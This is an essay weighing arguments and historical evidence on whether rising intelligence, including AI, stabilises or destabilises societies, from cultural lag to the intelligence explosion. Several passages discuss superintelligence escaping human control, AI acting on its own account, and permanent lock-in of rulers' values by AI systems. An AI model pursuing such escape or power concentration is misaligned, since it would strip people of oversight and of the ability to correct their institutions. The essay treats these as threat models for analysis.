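# Does greater intelligence make societies more or less stable? The arguments and the record of adapting to technological change

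## The question, and what intelligence, stability and adaptation mean

Scholars have argued for about a century over whether societies can keep up with their own inventions. The argument widened in the 1960s, when a few scholars began to expect machines that would do the inventing. The general question is whether a society becomes more or less stable as the intelligence of its people, organisations or machines grows. One camp holds that people and institutions adjust faster as technology changes faster, and cites the twentieth century as evidence. The other holds that growing intelligence produces dangers and disruption faster than anyone can absorb them.

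Sam Altman (2025), who runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, stated the first view strongly in his June essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He expected technological progress to keep accelerating and people to stay capable of adapting "to almost anything". He conceded that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but he concluded from the change in jobs after the industrial revolution that people will again find new things to do and new things to want. The path he recommended begins with solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people collectively want over the long term. He relies on society being resilient and quick to learn only after that step.

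In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that once minds greater than human ones drive progress, progress will speed up and produce still greater minds, which will arrive sooner. I. J. Good, a British statistician, had described the same loop in the 1960s and called it an intelligence explosion. Vinge compared the coming step with the earlier one from animals to humans. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought the next step would look to humans like "an exponential runaway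 beyond any hope of control".

Vinge saw little hope in prohibition, because he thought each advance in automation gives such a large advantage that a country which bans it just lets someone else get it first. He also acknowledged that the Singularity might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, he wrote, computer hardware might level off well short of the brain's computing power.

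Both men noticed how fast novelty wears off, but they drew opposite conclusions. Altman observed that people quickly go from amazement that a machine can write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it will write a novel, and he expected that living through the change would feel manageable. Vinge observed that radical ideas which once took decades to reach the wider culture now seemed to take about eighteen months. He saw this as a sign of the approaching runaway, though he added that he might just be losing his imagination with age. People can be used to a technology and still have no say over what it does next, so the change could feel as manageable as Altman expected even if Vinge is right about who controls it.

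### Cultural lag and future shock

One of two older ideas behind the dispute is cultural lag, which the American sociologist William Ogburn described in 1922 as the delay between a change in technology and the matching change in customs and institutions. He argued that the parts of a culture depend on one another, so a change in industry calls for changes in education, law or family life. But the parts change at different speeds, and in modern times technology often changes first. Ogburn did not present this as a universal law, and he thought a society with enough foresight could in principle make both changes together.

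His most careful example was industrial accidents in the United States. Before machine industry, accidents at work were few, and the common law of negligence, under which the injured person sued whoever was at fault, handled them tolerably well. Factories and railways multiplied the injuries. From about 1840, judges also accepted three defences that made employers very hard to sue: that the worker had taken on the risk with the job, that he had been careless himself, or that a fellow worker's carelessness had caused the injury. The eventual remedy was workmen's compensation, which paid injured workers almost automatically. Five states had such laws in force at the start of 1912, and 42 of the 48 had them ten years later.

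Ogburn had no early accident counts, so he used figures for coal, pig iron, railways, city population and industrial employment to judge when the laws had become necessary. He settled on the years between 1850 and 1870 and dated the remedy to about 1915, a lag of roughly half a century. He estimated that about 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910, assuming the accident rates of the 1910s had held throughout.

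In her 2023 master's thesis, *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, Heather Osborne finds the hypothesis unsound both as science and as theory. She lists faults including ambiguity, selective choice of cases, difficulty of measurement, and an assumption that change amounts to progress. The measurement problem is serious for Ogburn's own example. He could date the end of the lag fairly well because legislatures pass laws on particular days. But the beginning is his judgement of when they should have passed them, and another historian could move it by twenty years without misreading any figures. The harm during the interval is better established. Ogburn cites a New York investigation of 902 accidents in which 44 per cent of the injured received no compensation, not even for medical expenses.

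Alvin Toffler, a journalist who became a futurist, shifted the focus from institutions to individuals. He coined the term future shock in a 1965 magazine essay, by analogy with the culture shock of travellers abroad. Boing Boing's *Why all of us need to be futurists* (2016) quotes a passage from the essay in which Toffler asks readers to imagine an entire society, including its weakest and most traditional members, suddenly moved into a new world. His 1970 book *Future Shock* defined the condition as physical and psychological distress caused by overloading the body's adaptive systems and a person's ability to make decisions. Toffler credited Ogburn with showing the strain between parts of society that change at unequal rates. He added a second strain, between how fast people's surroundings change and the limited speed at which people can respond.

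People often quote Toffler's thesis loosely, but any test of it depends on what he claimed. He argued that rapid change overwhelms people mentally and physically, so a stock-market crash or a failed government doesn't confirm the thesis unless the people involved were also overwhelmed. He thought even welcome changes strain people if they come too fast. In the essay, he wrote that most people then alive would grow increasingly disoriented, but in the book he made a far smaller claim, about "millions" of ordinary people, many of them in the richest countries.

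The book's thesis is that there are discoverable limits to how much change a human being can absorb, and that societies were speeding up without first finding them. In the essay, he had allowed that human adaptability might have limits that nobody had yet defined. He never said where the limit lies, which makes the thesis hard to refute, because however well people have coped so far, they may not have reached it yet.

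Toffler's best evidence came from medicine. Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe of the University of Washington had asked thousands of people to rank life events by the adjustment they demand. The death of a spouse scored 100 points, a move to a new home about 20 and a vacation 13. Rahe and Ransom Arthur, a Navy psychiatrist, then gave a questionnaire on such events to some 3,000 men aboard three cruisers about to leave San Diego, and checked the ships' medical records about six months later. The 10% of the men with the most change in the preceding year had one and a half to two times as much illness as the 10% with the least.

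That correlation is striking, but it only weakly supports a thesis about accelerating technology. People also suffered bereavement, debt and trouble with in-laws in centuries when technology hardly changed. The researchers compared sailors with each other and did not compare different decades. Some of the changes on the questionnaire, such as altered sleeping and eating habits, may have been early signs of illness rather than causes.

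A futurist looking back after 45 years in APF Compass' *Future Shock Revisited* (2015) thought that people had turned out more adaptive and resilient than Toffler forecast, but granted that one could make a compelling case either way. This is only an informed opinion, though surveys of stress and well-being can provide further evidence.

### Intelligence, adaptation and response time

Intelligence here means the ability to reach goals across many kinds of task, whether in a person, a group or a machine. The definition doesn't specify which goals, so a gang of clever swindlers and a good public health service both have plenty of intelligence. It also covers combinations of people and machines. Vinge remarked in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good computer workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He thought amplifying human intelligence in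 this way might be an easier way to create superhuman minds than building them from scratch.

He drew another distinction that bears on stability, between a faster mind and a better one. He called a human-like mind running at very high speed "weak superhumanity", and doubted that speeding up a dog's mind, even to give it a thousand years of experience, would produce any human insight. A society can likewise gain speed without gaining judgement, as when a bank automates its lending decisions but keeps its old criteria for who gets a loan.

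Adaptation means changes in behaviour, skills, rules or technology that reduce the harm done by an earlier change. Getting used to something does not count. A town adapts to the smell of its tannery by moving the tannery downwind, not by ceasing to notice the smell. Much of what Altman describes in his passages on wonder turning into routine is people getting used to change. His example of workers finding new occupations after the industrial revolution is adaptation, so the evidence on it is more useful.

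Response time is the time from the start of a harm or disruption to an effective remedy. It has two parts, detection and action. Detection ends when someone has established that the harm is happening and roughly what causes it, and action takes up the rest. Ogburn's example of work accidents shows why the two should be separated. American courts were hearing injured workers' suits by the early 1840s, and Germany had a compensation law in the 1880s, about thirty years before most American states. So for at least the last three decades of the delay, Americans knew of the harm and had a working remedy to copy. Better science would have done little to shorten that part of the delay, because the remedy required legislatures to act and most of them didn't before about 1910.

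The response must also be effective. Alabama amended its liability law in 1885, and other states followed with their own reforms. Yet in the first decade of the twentieth century, after New York had passed such a reform, insurers there were paying on only one in eight reported injuries. A partial remedy like this does not end the response time. A shorter response time also does not prove by itself that a society is coping better, because a faster-growing harm can do more damage in five years than a slow one did in fifty.

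### Three senses of stability

"Stable" has at least three meanings in this debate, which the example of a village bakery can illustrate. Survival means the bakery is still trading after a fire. Steadiness means that if the oven breaks on Monday, there is bread again on Tuesday. Permanence means the same family sells the same loaves from the same counter as in 1950. A bakery may survive for a century even though its owners and recipes change every few years, and one that has never changed its bread may still go bankrupt.

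Survival means that a society does not collapse and nothing destroys it. Steadiness means that shocks are small and the society recovers quickly. Permanence means that its institutions, values or rulers stay the same. Permanence is not always good, since slave-holding societies had very long-lasting institutions. Its extreme form is lock-in, where nobody can displace a set of values or rulers any longer.

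More intelligence can raise one of these and lower another. A society that becomes much better at science can make vaccines sooner, which helps it survive a plague, but its inventions can also wipe out a trade that employed half a town, which makes it less steady. A government that acquires machines able to read every message its citizens send may keep its rulers in power for good and its streets calm. But if people are afraid to report bad news, the government will be slower to discover its own mistakes, and one of those mistakes may eventually be fatal.

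The two forecasts look different once we separate survival from permanence. Altman expected society to survive if someone solves the safety problems, but he also expected some very hard periods and, over decades, something like a new social contract. He was forecasting low permanence, and he welcomed it. Vinge named the physical extinction of humanity, a failure of survival, as one possible outcome. In his most optimistic case, humans become their own successors, which preserves a kind of survival but no permanence. Everyday arguments confuse the two senses in a similar way. One person fears that AI will bring chaos, and another fears that it will keep a dictatorship in power indefinitely. Both say that AI threatens stability, but the second person fears too much permanence.

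### Three questions that people run together

We can ask whether smarter individuals behave more stably, that is, whether they keep agreements, plan ahead and avoid violence more than others do. Researchers study this by comparing people's test scores with their conduct, and by running experiments in which they group players by ability and watch whether they cooperate. Such work can be quite rigorous, but it describes people inside a society whose laws and customs already exist.

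The answer for individuals doesn't tell us whether a society with more total intelligence is more stable. For example, a hundred drivers who are each clever enough to find a short cut will jam it if they all take it. The distribution of intelligence also matters, as well as the total. One of Vinge's informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying the minds of some individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Comparisons between countries and periods provide some evidence, but countries differ in too many ways to isolate intelligence as the cause. Mathematical models and experiments with groups of people or AI agents can isolate it, but they leave out most of what makes up a real society.

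The question of whether societies adjust quickly enough to keep up with faster change would arise even if intelligence stayed constant. Vinge treated it separately. He thought that without superhuman minds, ordinary progress would bring a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. The relevant evidence includes statistics on jobs, wages and well-being, and case histories in which both a harm and its remedy can be dated. Automated trading and other systems that act in fractions of a second show what happens when people clearly respond more slowly than the technology acts.

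The answer depends largely on whether response times shrink as technology speeds up. Toffler treated the pace at which humans can adapt as limited, while Jason Crawford, who writes on the history of progress, has replied that the ability to adapt has been speeding up too. Even if Crawford is right about the past, technology could speed up in the future while human thought, learning and institutions stay at their old pace (asymmetric acceleration). After the industrial revolution, people did both the inventing and the adjusting. Altman's example is therefore good evidence of how workers fared when new machines arrived at the pace of human inventors, but weaker evidence of what would happen if machines took over the inventing.

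## Arguments that intelligence makes societies more stable

### Detection and response get faster too

In *Do we get better or worse at adapting to change?*, an essay on his website The Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford responds to Vinge and Toffler. He agrees that change is accelerating but argues that adapting need not become harder, because the progress that causes the changes also gives people better means of dealing with them. The fear that technology will change faster than society can adapt depends on an assumption about how fast society can adapt, and Crawford thinks most people assume, without saying so, that this speed is fixed.

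Some of those means help people detect dangers. Scientists now monitor a huge range of things that matter to people, and when new chemicals began to deplete the ozone layer, they noticed and forecast the effects before much harm had occurred. Crawford says no earlier society could have done this. Other means help people respond. The internet spreads news of a danger instantly, and journalists see it as their duty to warn people. Transport networks can take people and cargo anywhere on the globe, and flexible factories with a dependable energy supply can make whatever is lacking. If he is right, the same things that speed up change also help societies respond to it faster.

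Crawford goes further and suggests that people have been getting better at adapting even relative to the pace of change. His examples run from the fall of the Bronze Age kingdoms to covid. For example, white phosphorus matches, which rotted factory workers' jaws, were in use for more than 80 years before they were widely banned, but radium paint, which did similar damage, went out of use within 56 years. He admits that he thought of the examples off the top of his head, without a full survey, and that confirmation bias may have affected his choice. He also says nothing guarantees that the trend will continue. He concludes only that if technology did outpace people's ability to adapt in the near future, it would reverse a long trend, not just make an old problem worse.

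The comparison with the pace of change is the weakest part of Crawford's argument, because he gives no figures for how fast the hazards spread. The response time fell by about a third, from 82 years to 56. If new industrial poisons reached workers twice as fast in the twentieth century as in the nineteenth, a society that responded a third sooner would still have fallen behind.

His list of improvements also leaves out legislatures, whose slowness caused much of the delay in Ogburn's example of work accidents. The networks that carry remedies also carry harms. For example, airlines can deliver a vaccine, but they can also spread the virus, usually before the vaccine arrives.

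Altman's claim that people can adapt to almost anything goes further than Crawford's, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, disputes it. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, he argues that some changes, like decapitation, "kill you, dead", so nobody can adapt to them, and that others take away the resources people need to survive or compete. He also rejects the comparison with earlier changes in work. Earlier tools made humans more capable, which gave them new things to do. If AI systems can do everything better, they can do the new jobs too, except for those that only count when a human does them. He cites chess, where for a brief period a human working with a computer could beat a computer alone, until the human no longer added anything.

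The point about decapitation is hard to dispute, since people have to be alive to adapt. The point about jobs depends on machines becoming better than people at everything, including manual work. But Altman himself expects something like that. He predicts robots that build other robots and, by 2035, discoveries that people can hardly imagine today. Mowshowitz complains mainly that this forecast for machines doesn't fit Altman's forecast for people, which is that they will live much as before but with better tools.

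By December 2025, Altman was worried about the rate of change in the world. He told the host of *The Tonight Show* that no other technology had spread so fast, the journalist Preston Fore reported in *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, is worried* (2025). He wanted companies to introduce AI in a way that gives people time to adapt, and said "you could imagine us getting that wrong". He still had no doubt that people would find new jobs. These views are compatible, but his concern about timing makes successful adaptation depend partly on how fast companies like his release their systems, whereas his June essay had attributed it more to human nature.

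### Von Neumann's hope and his fear

The appeal to humanity's past record predates the debate about AI. John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to develop both the modern computer and the hydrogen bomb, made it in *Can we survive technology?* (1955), an essay for *Fortune* magazine. At the end, he asked whether people could make the required adjustments quickly enough. The most hopeful answer, he thought, was that the human species had faced similar tests before and seemed to have "a congenital ability to come through, after varying amounts of trouble". He thought it unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe in advance, and said only that people would need patience, flexibility and intelligence. The Institute for Advanced Study, where he was a professor, reprints just this ending in *Of Historical Note*, although the rest of the essay is much darker.

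Unlike Crawford, von Neumann thought that human reaction times and habits largely fix how long people take to do things. Faster technology therefore mostly leads people to carry out larger operations in the same time, rather than the same operations sooner, as when a firm that once served a county begins to serve a continent. From the middle of the eighteenth century to the early twentieth, there was always room to expand into new territory and form larger political units. This room, which von Neumann called a safety factor, absorbed the tensions that new technology caused. By 1955 it had nearly run out, because operations had grown to the size of the earth.

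He saw the results first in war. During the First World War, people remarked that a single British admiral could lose the whole empire in an afternoon, yet his ships were fairly safe from surprise inventions. He feared that with nuclear weapons, even a minor invention could decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure. He expected the crisis to go far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980.

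This account makes his ending much less reassuring. If people coped with the industrial revolution by spreading out, their success is weak evidence of how they will cope once there is nowhere left to spread. Earlier tests were also mostly local. When a Bronze Age kingdom fell, the species survived because people elsewhere carried on. Also, only a species that has survived all its tests so far can look back on them, so a perfect record of survival is partly what any observer would find, however risky the tests had been.

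Von Neumann also doubted that people could keep the useful technologies and drop the dangerous ones. He thought the two were so closely related that attempts to separate military science from open science had succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), the innovation economist Matt Clancy quotes the passage but is less discouraged by it. He argues that if AI may soon transform society, a few years in which the protective technology exists and the harmful one doesn't could be quite valuable.

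Von Neumann thought that what remained was a long sequence of small, correct decisions. Larry Kummer reprinted the essay with notes in Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity’s greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), and points out that some of its forecasts failed. Energy did not become free within a few decades, and scientists still could not predict the effects of deliberately changing the climate. Nuclear weapons had also spread less and caused far less international tension than people expected in the 1950s. That is some evidence that the small decisions were good ones, though Kummer wondered whether the luck was running out.

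The decisions may also improve as societies grow richer. Clancy describes models by the economists Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner in which inventors can work on either ordinary products or safety. As people become wealthier, extra consumption adds less to their lives, while staying alive remains as valuable as before, so they accept slower growth in return for a better chance of survival. Clancy finds signs of this shift in rich countries over recent decades. Health has taken a rising share of both research and total spending, and the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970.

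But these are correlations, as Clancy acknowledges, and much of the spending goes to dangers that people face individually. Someone who pays for a heart operation may still vote against funding protection from a virus that could infect everyone. Clancy takes his estimates of that danger from a forecasting tournament, in which the median expert gave a 10.25% chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within some five-year period by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-term questions, gave 4%. Neither group seems to have expected richer societies to bring the danger close to zero.

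### Smarter people as problem solvers

Wealth makes societies safer indirectly, and making people smarter would do so more directly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg defended that idea in a 2009 article on cognitive enhancement, which they took to include education and computer software as well as drugs. They argued that smarter people would solve society's pressing problems more readily, and that much of the benefit would go to others. If a smarter researcher finds a treatment for malaria, people who are no smarter than before can take it. Height is different if its only advantage is being taller than the neighbours, because then making everyone taller achieves nothing. Bostrom and Sandberg also pointed to economists' estimates of the harm done by lead, which lowers intelligence slightly. They thought that if losing a few IQ points harms a society greatly,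 gaining a few would plausibly bring benefits of a similar size.

The malaria example works because the parasite isn't getting smarter too. Other problems involve opponents who can also become more intelligent. If fraud investigators and swindlers both become cleverer, the public may be no safer, and if the builders of weapons improve faster than the builders of defences, the public will be less safe. Some problems also persist for reasons other than a lack of intelligence, as when injured American workers went without compensation.

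The twentieth century is a rough test of whether greater intelligence makes societies more stable. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson noted that average IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous hundred years, and he attributed the rise to better ways of teaching and thinking. Psychologists still dispute how much of it reflects real ability. Even if all of it does, the century included both the eradication of smallpox and two world wars, so it doesn't show a simple benefit or harm from greater intelligence.

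David Brin, a scientist and novelist, made a more desperate case in the same year. He wrote that the means of mass destruction were spreading so fast among nations, groups and individuals that everyone was doomed without a rapid growth in sanity and wisdom. Brin may be right about the need, but sanity and wisdom include a sense of which goals are worth having, which greater intelligence alone, as defined here, doesn't provide.

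### Slow institutions as a brake

Crawford's argument depends on societies becoming faster, but other writers are reassured by how slow they are, because institutions that take years to adopt a new technology also give people years to adjust to it.

The philosopher Max More made this argument against Vinge in 1998. He had no doubt that machines would one day reach human-level intelligence, but he doubted that they would quickly go far beyond it, or that the world would change within weeks if they did. He argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, so it would mostly have to work at their slower pace. More observed that businesses had used computers for decades before apparent gains in productivity followed, because they first had to redesign their procedures. He therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with change accelerating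 impressively but no sudden break. He allowed that physical changes might come much sooner if advanced robotics and nanotechnology (the manufacture of things molecule by molecule) arrived before superintelligence.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have developed a similar view. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they expect AI to have large effects too. They think these effects will take decades, even if the systems keep improving quickly. Researchers have to invent a method, and companies have to turn it into products. Users then have to learn what the products are good for, and finally organisations, laws and customs have to change. Each stage has its own limits on speed. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan noted that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, yet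 its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. He compared AI's adoption to the electrification of factories, which also required firms to change how they organised their work.

In a follow-up published that September, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it, so people have many opportunities to intervene. They don't claim to know what the effects will be. Many observers had expected AI to manipulate elections, which Narayanan and Kapoor believe had not happened, while the delusions that some chatbot users developed surprised most observers. The two therefore recommend resilience, meaning policies that let institutions react quickly to whatever happens. Von Neumann had similarly written that most first guesses about the social effects of a technology are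 wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor also changed their explanation for the feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast. They had attributed it to a cognitive bias, but now think it has a real cause. People who got the internet at home in the 1990s often waited several years for prices to fall, and picked up some experience at work or at a friend's house in the meantime. New AI capabilities reach hundreds of millions of people at once, so each person has to decide straight away whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor believe this has made real adoption only slightly faster, but they concede that people have lost the protection that the delay used to give them.

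One problem with relying on slow adoption as a brake is that it restrains mainly careful users. A hospital has to consider malpractice suits and regulators before it lets software make a diagnosis, while a blackmailer can try a new tool the day it comes out. The average share of working hours is therefore a poor measure of the danger, which depends on what the quickest and least scrupulous users do. Slow adoption can also delay the remedy. Narayanan and Kapoor cite American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous costs. An institution like that leaves plenty of time to adjust to any technology it might adopt, but it would be unlikely to respond quickly to technology adopted by others.

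The brake also depends on who is in control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of people's work to consist of controlling AI, according to the summary of their essay in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. If AI systems came to act on their own account, they might not have to wait for users to learn new habits. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, in rules and organisations, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. They admit in a note to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which systems repeatedly design better versions of themselves. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan called the framework correct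 and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". This is a large exception in an argument with Vinge, who predicted a discontinuity.

### Values that nobody can displace

Stability can also mean permanence. In 1998, Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence might bring the world to a lasting end state. He supposed that its makers would give it their own values unless they made a serious mistake, and that it would have no reason to change its most basic values, however clever it became. It would also have great power to make the world fit those values, and Bostrom suspected that it might have no independent competitors. The world would then head toward one of a fairly small number of states, each the one that best satisfies some set of values, and stay there. He thought a superintelligence could plausibly have the sole purpose of making as many park benches as possible, though he found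 it hard to imagine why anyone would build one.

Later writers call this lock-in. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examined in 2022 why no regime had been permanent. Rulers die, their successors want different things, and soldiers or officials sometimes refuse orders. Advanced AI might remove all these causes of change. A computer can store a detailed record of a ruler's values and correct copying errors, and AI systems that faithfully serve those values could replace the officials. The three argued that an institution run this way could plausibly keep its values for millions of years or more if it dominated the world and nothing from outside disrupted it.

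Almost nobody would want this kind of stability for values they reject. Many eighteenth-century governments protected slavery, and if one of them had owned such machines, the abolitionists might never have won. Even people who approve of today's values have reason to worry, because every earlier generation held some moral views that its descendants later found terrible. A locked-in society might be peaceful and recover quickly from storms and epidemics but have no way to discover that it was wrong about something important.

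It is uncertain whether any group could get far enough ahead to lock in its values. Sandberg argued in 1998 that such a group would need a technology that no other could stop, and a lead long enough to prevent all rivals from developing anything similar. It would also have to detect their attempts and be willing to use its power even against desperate counterattacks. The United States had the first nuclear weapons and still couldn't stop other countries from building their own. Sandberg expected that superintelligence would also emerge among competing groups, with plenty of earlier research and prototypes to draw on. But the American example is less reassuring if the technology itself can watch for rivals and do the work of a large state, because the United States needed human spies and soldiers for that.

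Altman wants to avoid such a concentration of power by making superintelligence cheap and widely available once the alignment problem is solved. Mowshowitz thinks the two aims conflict. He asks in what sense users have freedom if all the systems act on what people collectively want. Altman leaves society to set broad limits on what users may do, and Mowshowitz asks who will decide those limits and how.

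## Arguments that intelligence makes societies less stable

### Intelligence and destructive power

Phil Torres (2010), in *If Only We Were Smarter!*, argues that the record contradicts Bostrom and Sandberg's claim that smarter people would solve society's problems more readily. The first humans had larger brains than their ancestors and made the first stone tools. Brains and tools improved together over many generations, and about 300,000 years ago, around the time language emerged, people began making tools from several parts. Large animals died out wherever humans with these tools went, very likely because of both hunting and natural changes in climate. Extinctions continued after the invention of farming, and Torres puts the present rate at roughly 100 times the natural one.

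Torres also cites the rise in average IQ scores, which psychologists call the Flynn effect. He attributes it to people's surroundings, including their technology, rather than their genes. On this evidence, people are smarter than ever, and also more able to destroy themselves. Torres reports that experts put the chance that humanity will destroy itself within the next century at 25 to 50%, and concludes that more intelligence may make matters worse.

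Vinge had made a similar suggestion in 1998, in reply to comments on his idea of the Singularity. He found self-destruction quite a plausible future, and feared that the peaceful 1990s were only a pause before weapons of mass destruction became very widely available. He added that intelligence as "a self-lethal adaptation" would explain Fermi's paradox better than the Singularity would. The paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is that nobody has seen any sign of other civilisations, although the galaxy has had so much time and room for them. Their absence makes sense if intelligent species usually destroy themselves, whereas a species that became superintelligent ought to be easier to notice. But it would also make sense if life rarely begins, or rarely gets beyond microbes. Vinge offered the remark as one of several conjectures, and warned that they were not consistent with each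 other.

Torres's correlation is real, but many other things rose over the same period. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper about the risks of AI, Hanson notes that humanity's total power has consistently increased. This allowed the population to grow long ago, and more recently it has also raised incomes. Someone could use Torres's method to argue that intelligence increases population and income. Death rates also fell while IQ scores were rising.

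The timing is also a problem for Torres's claim. Brains grew over roughly two million years, and people with brains like ours hunted and gathered for tens of thousands of years, but nearly all the power to destroy a civilisation came in the last century or so, from accumulated knowledge and large organisations. Groups can be intelligent in the sense used here, so a version of the claim survives, but it is about science and states more than individual intelligence. In addition, most of the damage Torres describes fell on other species, and the human population kept growing while the large animals died out.

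Falling death rates don't refute Torres either, because they mostly describe ordinary years. Suppose a workshop replaces its hand tools with a steam engine. Fewer workers lose fingers each year, so the accident records improve, but if the boiler bursts, it kills everyone in the building. People can likewise live longer and more comfortably while the worst thing that could happen to them gets worse. We can't judge from a correlation whether intelligence has made societies safer, because that depends on how likely the worst case is and whether intelligence helps the people who might cause it more than the people trying to prevent it.

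### Why harming may be easier than helping

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that greater intelligence adds to the danger of mass harm, and defended the argument in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011). They claim that it is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good. As science advances, small groups and even individuals become able to harm millions of people, and in a population of billions at least a few people will want to. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science and so increase the danger. They conclude that scientific progress is in one respect for the worse until someone finds an effective way to make people more moral.

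Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu doubt that education alone will make people moral enough to handle modern weapons safely. They argue that human moral instincts evolved in small groups with simple tools, whose members could affect only their immediate surroundings, and that people now rely on the same instincts when deciding how to use nuclear and biological weapons. They therefore recommend research into moral bioenhancement, which means using genetic or other biological methods to make people more altruistic and fair.

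A rough calculation shows why the number of people with access to such weapons matters. Suppose each person able to cause a global catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others. With a thousand such people, the chance that at least one does it is about 0.1% a year. With a million, it is about 63%. Persson and Savulescu expect that perhaps millions will have this power this century. If moral enhancement made everyone ten times less likely to use it, the yearly chance with a million people would still be almost 10%. At these invented rates, limiting access to a thousand people would reduce the risk more than morally enhancing all million.

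The argument also depends on whether it is easier to harm people than to save them. Persson and Savulescu point out that most people who drive could kill several others on any day by steering into a crowd. Few ever get the chance to save as many, because that many lives must be in danger and they must have the means to prevent the deaths.

The bioethicist John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, calls the claim "totally implausible". He gives the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who stopped a man from setting off a bomb on a flight to Detroit with 290 people aboard in December 2009. Saving them took no longer than killing them would have. Harris adds that a nurse can vaccinate a queue of children in a few minutes. The vaccine took a long time to develop, but so did the gun. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 to 500 million people in the twentieth century, and its eradication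 still saves lives every year.

Persson and Savulescu reply that Schuringa could save the passengers only because somebody was trying to kill them. The World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox ran for ten years and had to reach every country, however poor or badly run, while spreading a disease deliberately takes less time and less medical knowledge. Their more general argument doesn't depend on counting cases. They compare a person's life to a house of cards, because it depends on countless conditions and removing any one of them is enough to end it. Protecting one condition helps only if all the others hold.

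Their extreme case is what they call Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on the planet impossible forever. No act could do as much good, because none could guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever. Harris wrote that nobody can ensure safety, and they took this as conceding their point.

They are probably right about single acts, but how a society fares depends on how many people attack and how many protect, what tools they have, and whether anyone can repair the damage. Breaking a window is far easier than making one, yet most windows are intact because few people want to break them and glaziers replace broken ones. Greater intelligence could help with protection and repair. Ultimate Harm is different because nobody would be left to do the repairs. The argument is therefore much stronger as a warning about survival than as a prediction that societies will become less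 stable.

Harris also replies that wickedness is only one source of catastrophe. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have global village idiots. Incompetent people can cause disasters too, and asteroids and new diseases can cause them without anyone acting immorally. Faster science might help with all of these, and people die every day from causes it could have prevented. Persson and Savulescu accept that incompetence is dangerous. They claim that moral enhancement is necessary to remove the danger, but not that it would be enough.

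Elizabeth Fenton's *The perils of failing to enhance* similarly argues that caution can do harm. Persson and Savulescu had compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of winning a small amount. Fenton objects that the gain is small only for people who already live well. People who struggle with disease, disability or failed crops have far more to gain. Humanity's survival may also depend on better science, for example to limit climate change, so refusing to enhance people's abilities could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

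Fenton's other objection is that moral bioenhancement would itself require a great deal of new science, so slowing science would delay the remedy. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, extend Harris's complaint about delay in the same way. Persson and Savulescu replied to Fenton in *The turn for ultimate harm* (2011), which *The current debate* judges largely successful, except that it left this objection unanswered. But they addressed the objection in their reply to Harris, saying it would hardly be coherent to halt cognitive enhancement that might be needed to find moral enhancement in time, and asking why people couldn't have both.

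If, as they reply, moral enhancement depends on faster science, their argument no longer supports slowing science down. It supports directing some of the effort towards morality. Yet they also speculate that technological development has been for the worse overall since about the middle of the twentieth century, when it first provided the means of Ultimate Harm, and will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly. They see almost no chance of giving up those means, so they recommend more progress as the way out of a danger created by earlier progress.

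Intelligence and morality may also be harder to separate than they suppose, an objection that *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) develops. Harris argues that racism, for example, usually rests on false beliefs, which education and clearer thinking can correct. But he also admits that people are very bad at doing what they know they should. An embezzler usually knows that stealing is wrong, so greater intelligence would mostly make him harder to catch.

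### Technology that speeds up while people don't

Societies could also become less stable without anyone intending harm, because they have to make too many decisions at once. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect that AI systems able to do researchers' work would produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans, because developers keep making the systems more capable and efficient and adding computers to run them. While AI does only a small share of the world's thinking, this growth hardly affects the total. Once AI's share rivals the human share, the total begins to grow far faster than ever before, and they expect technological progress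 to speed up too.

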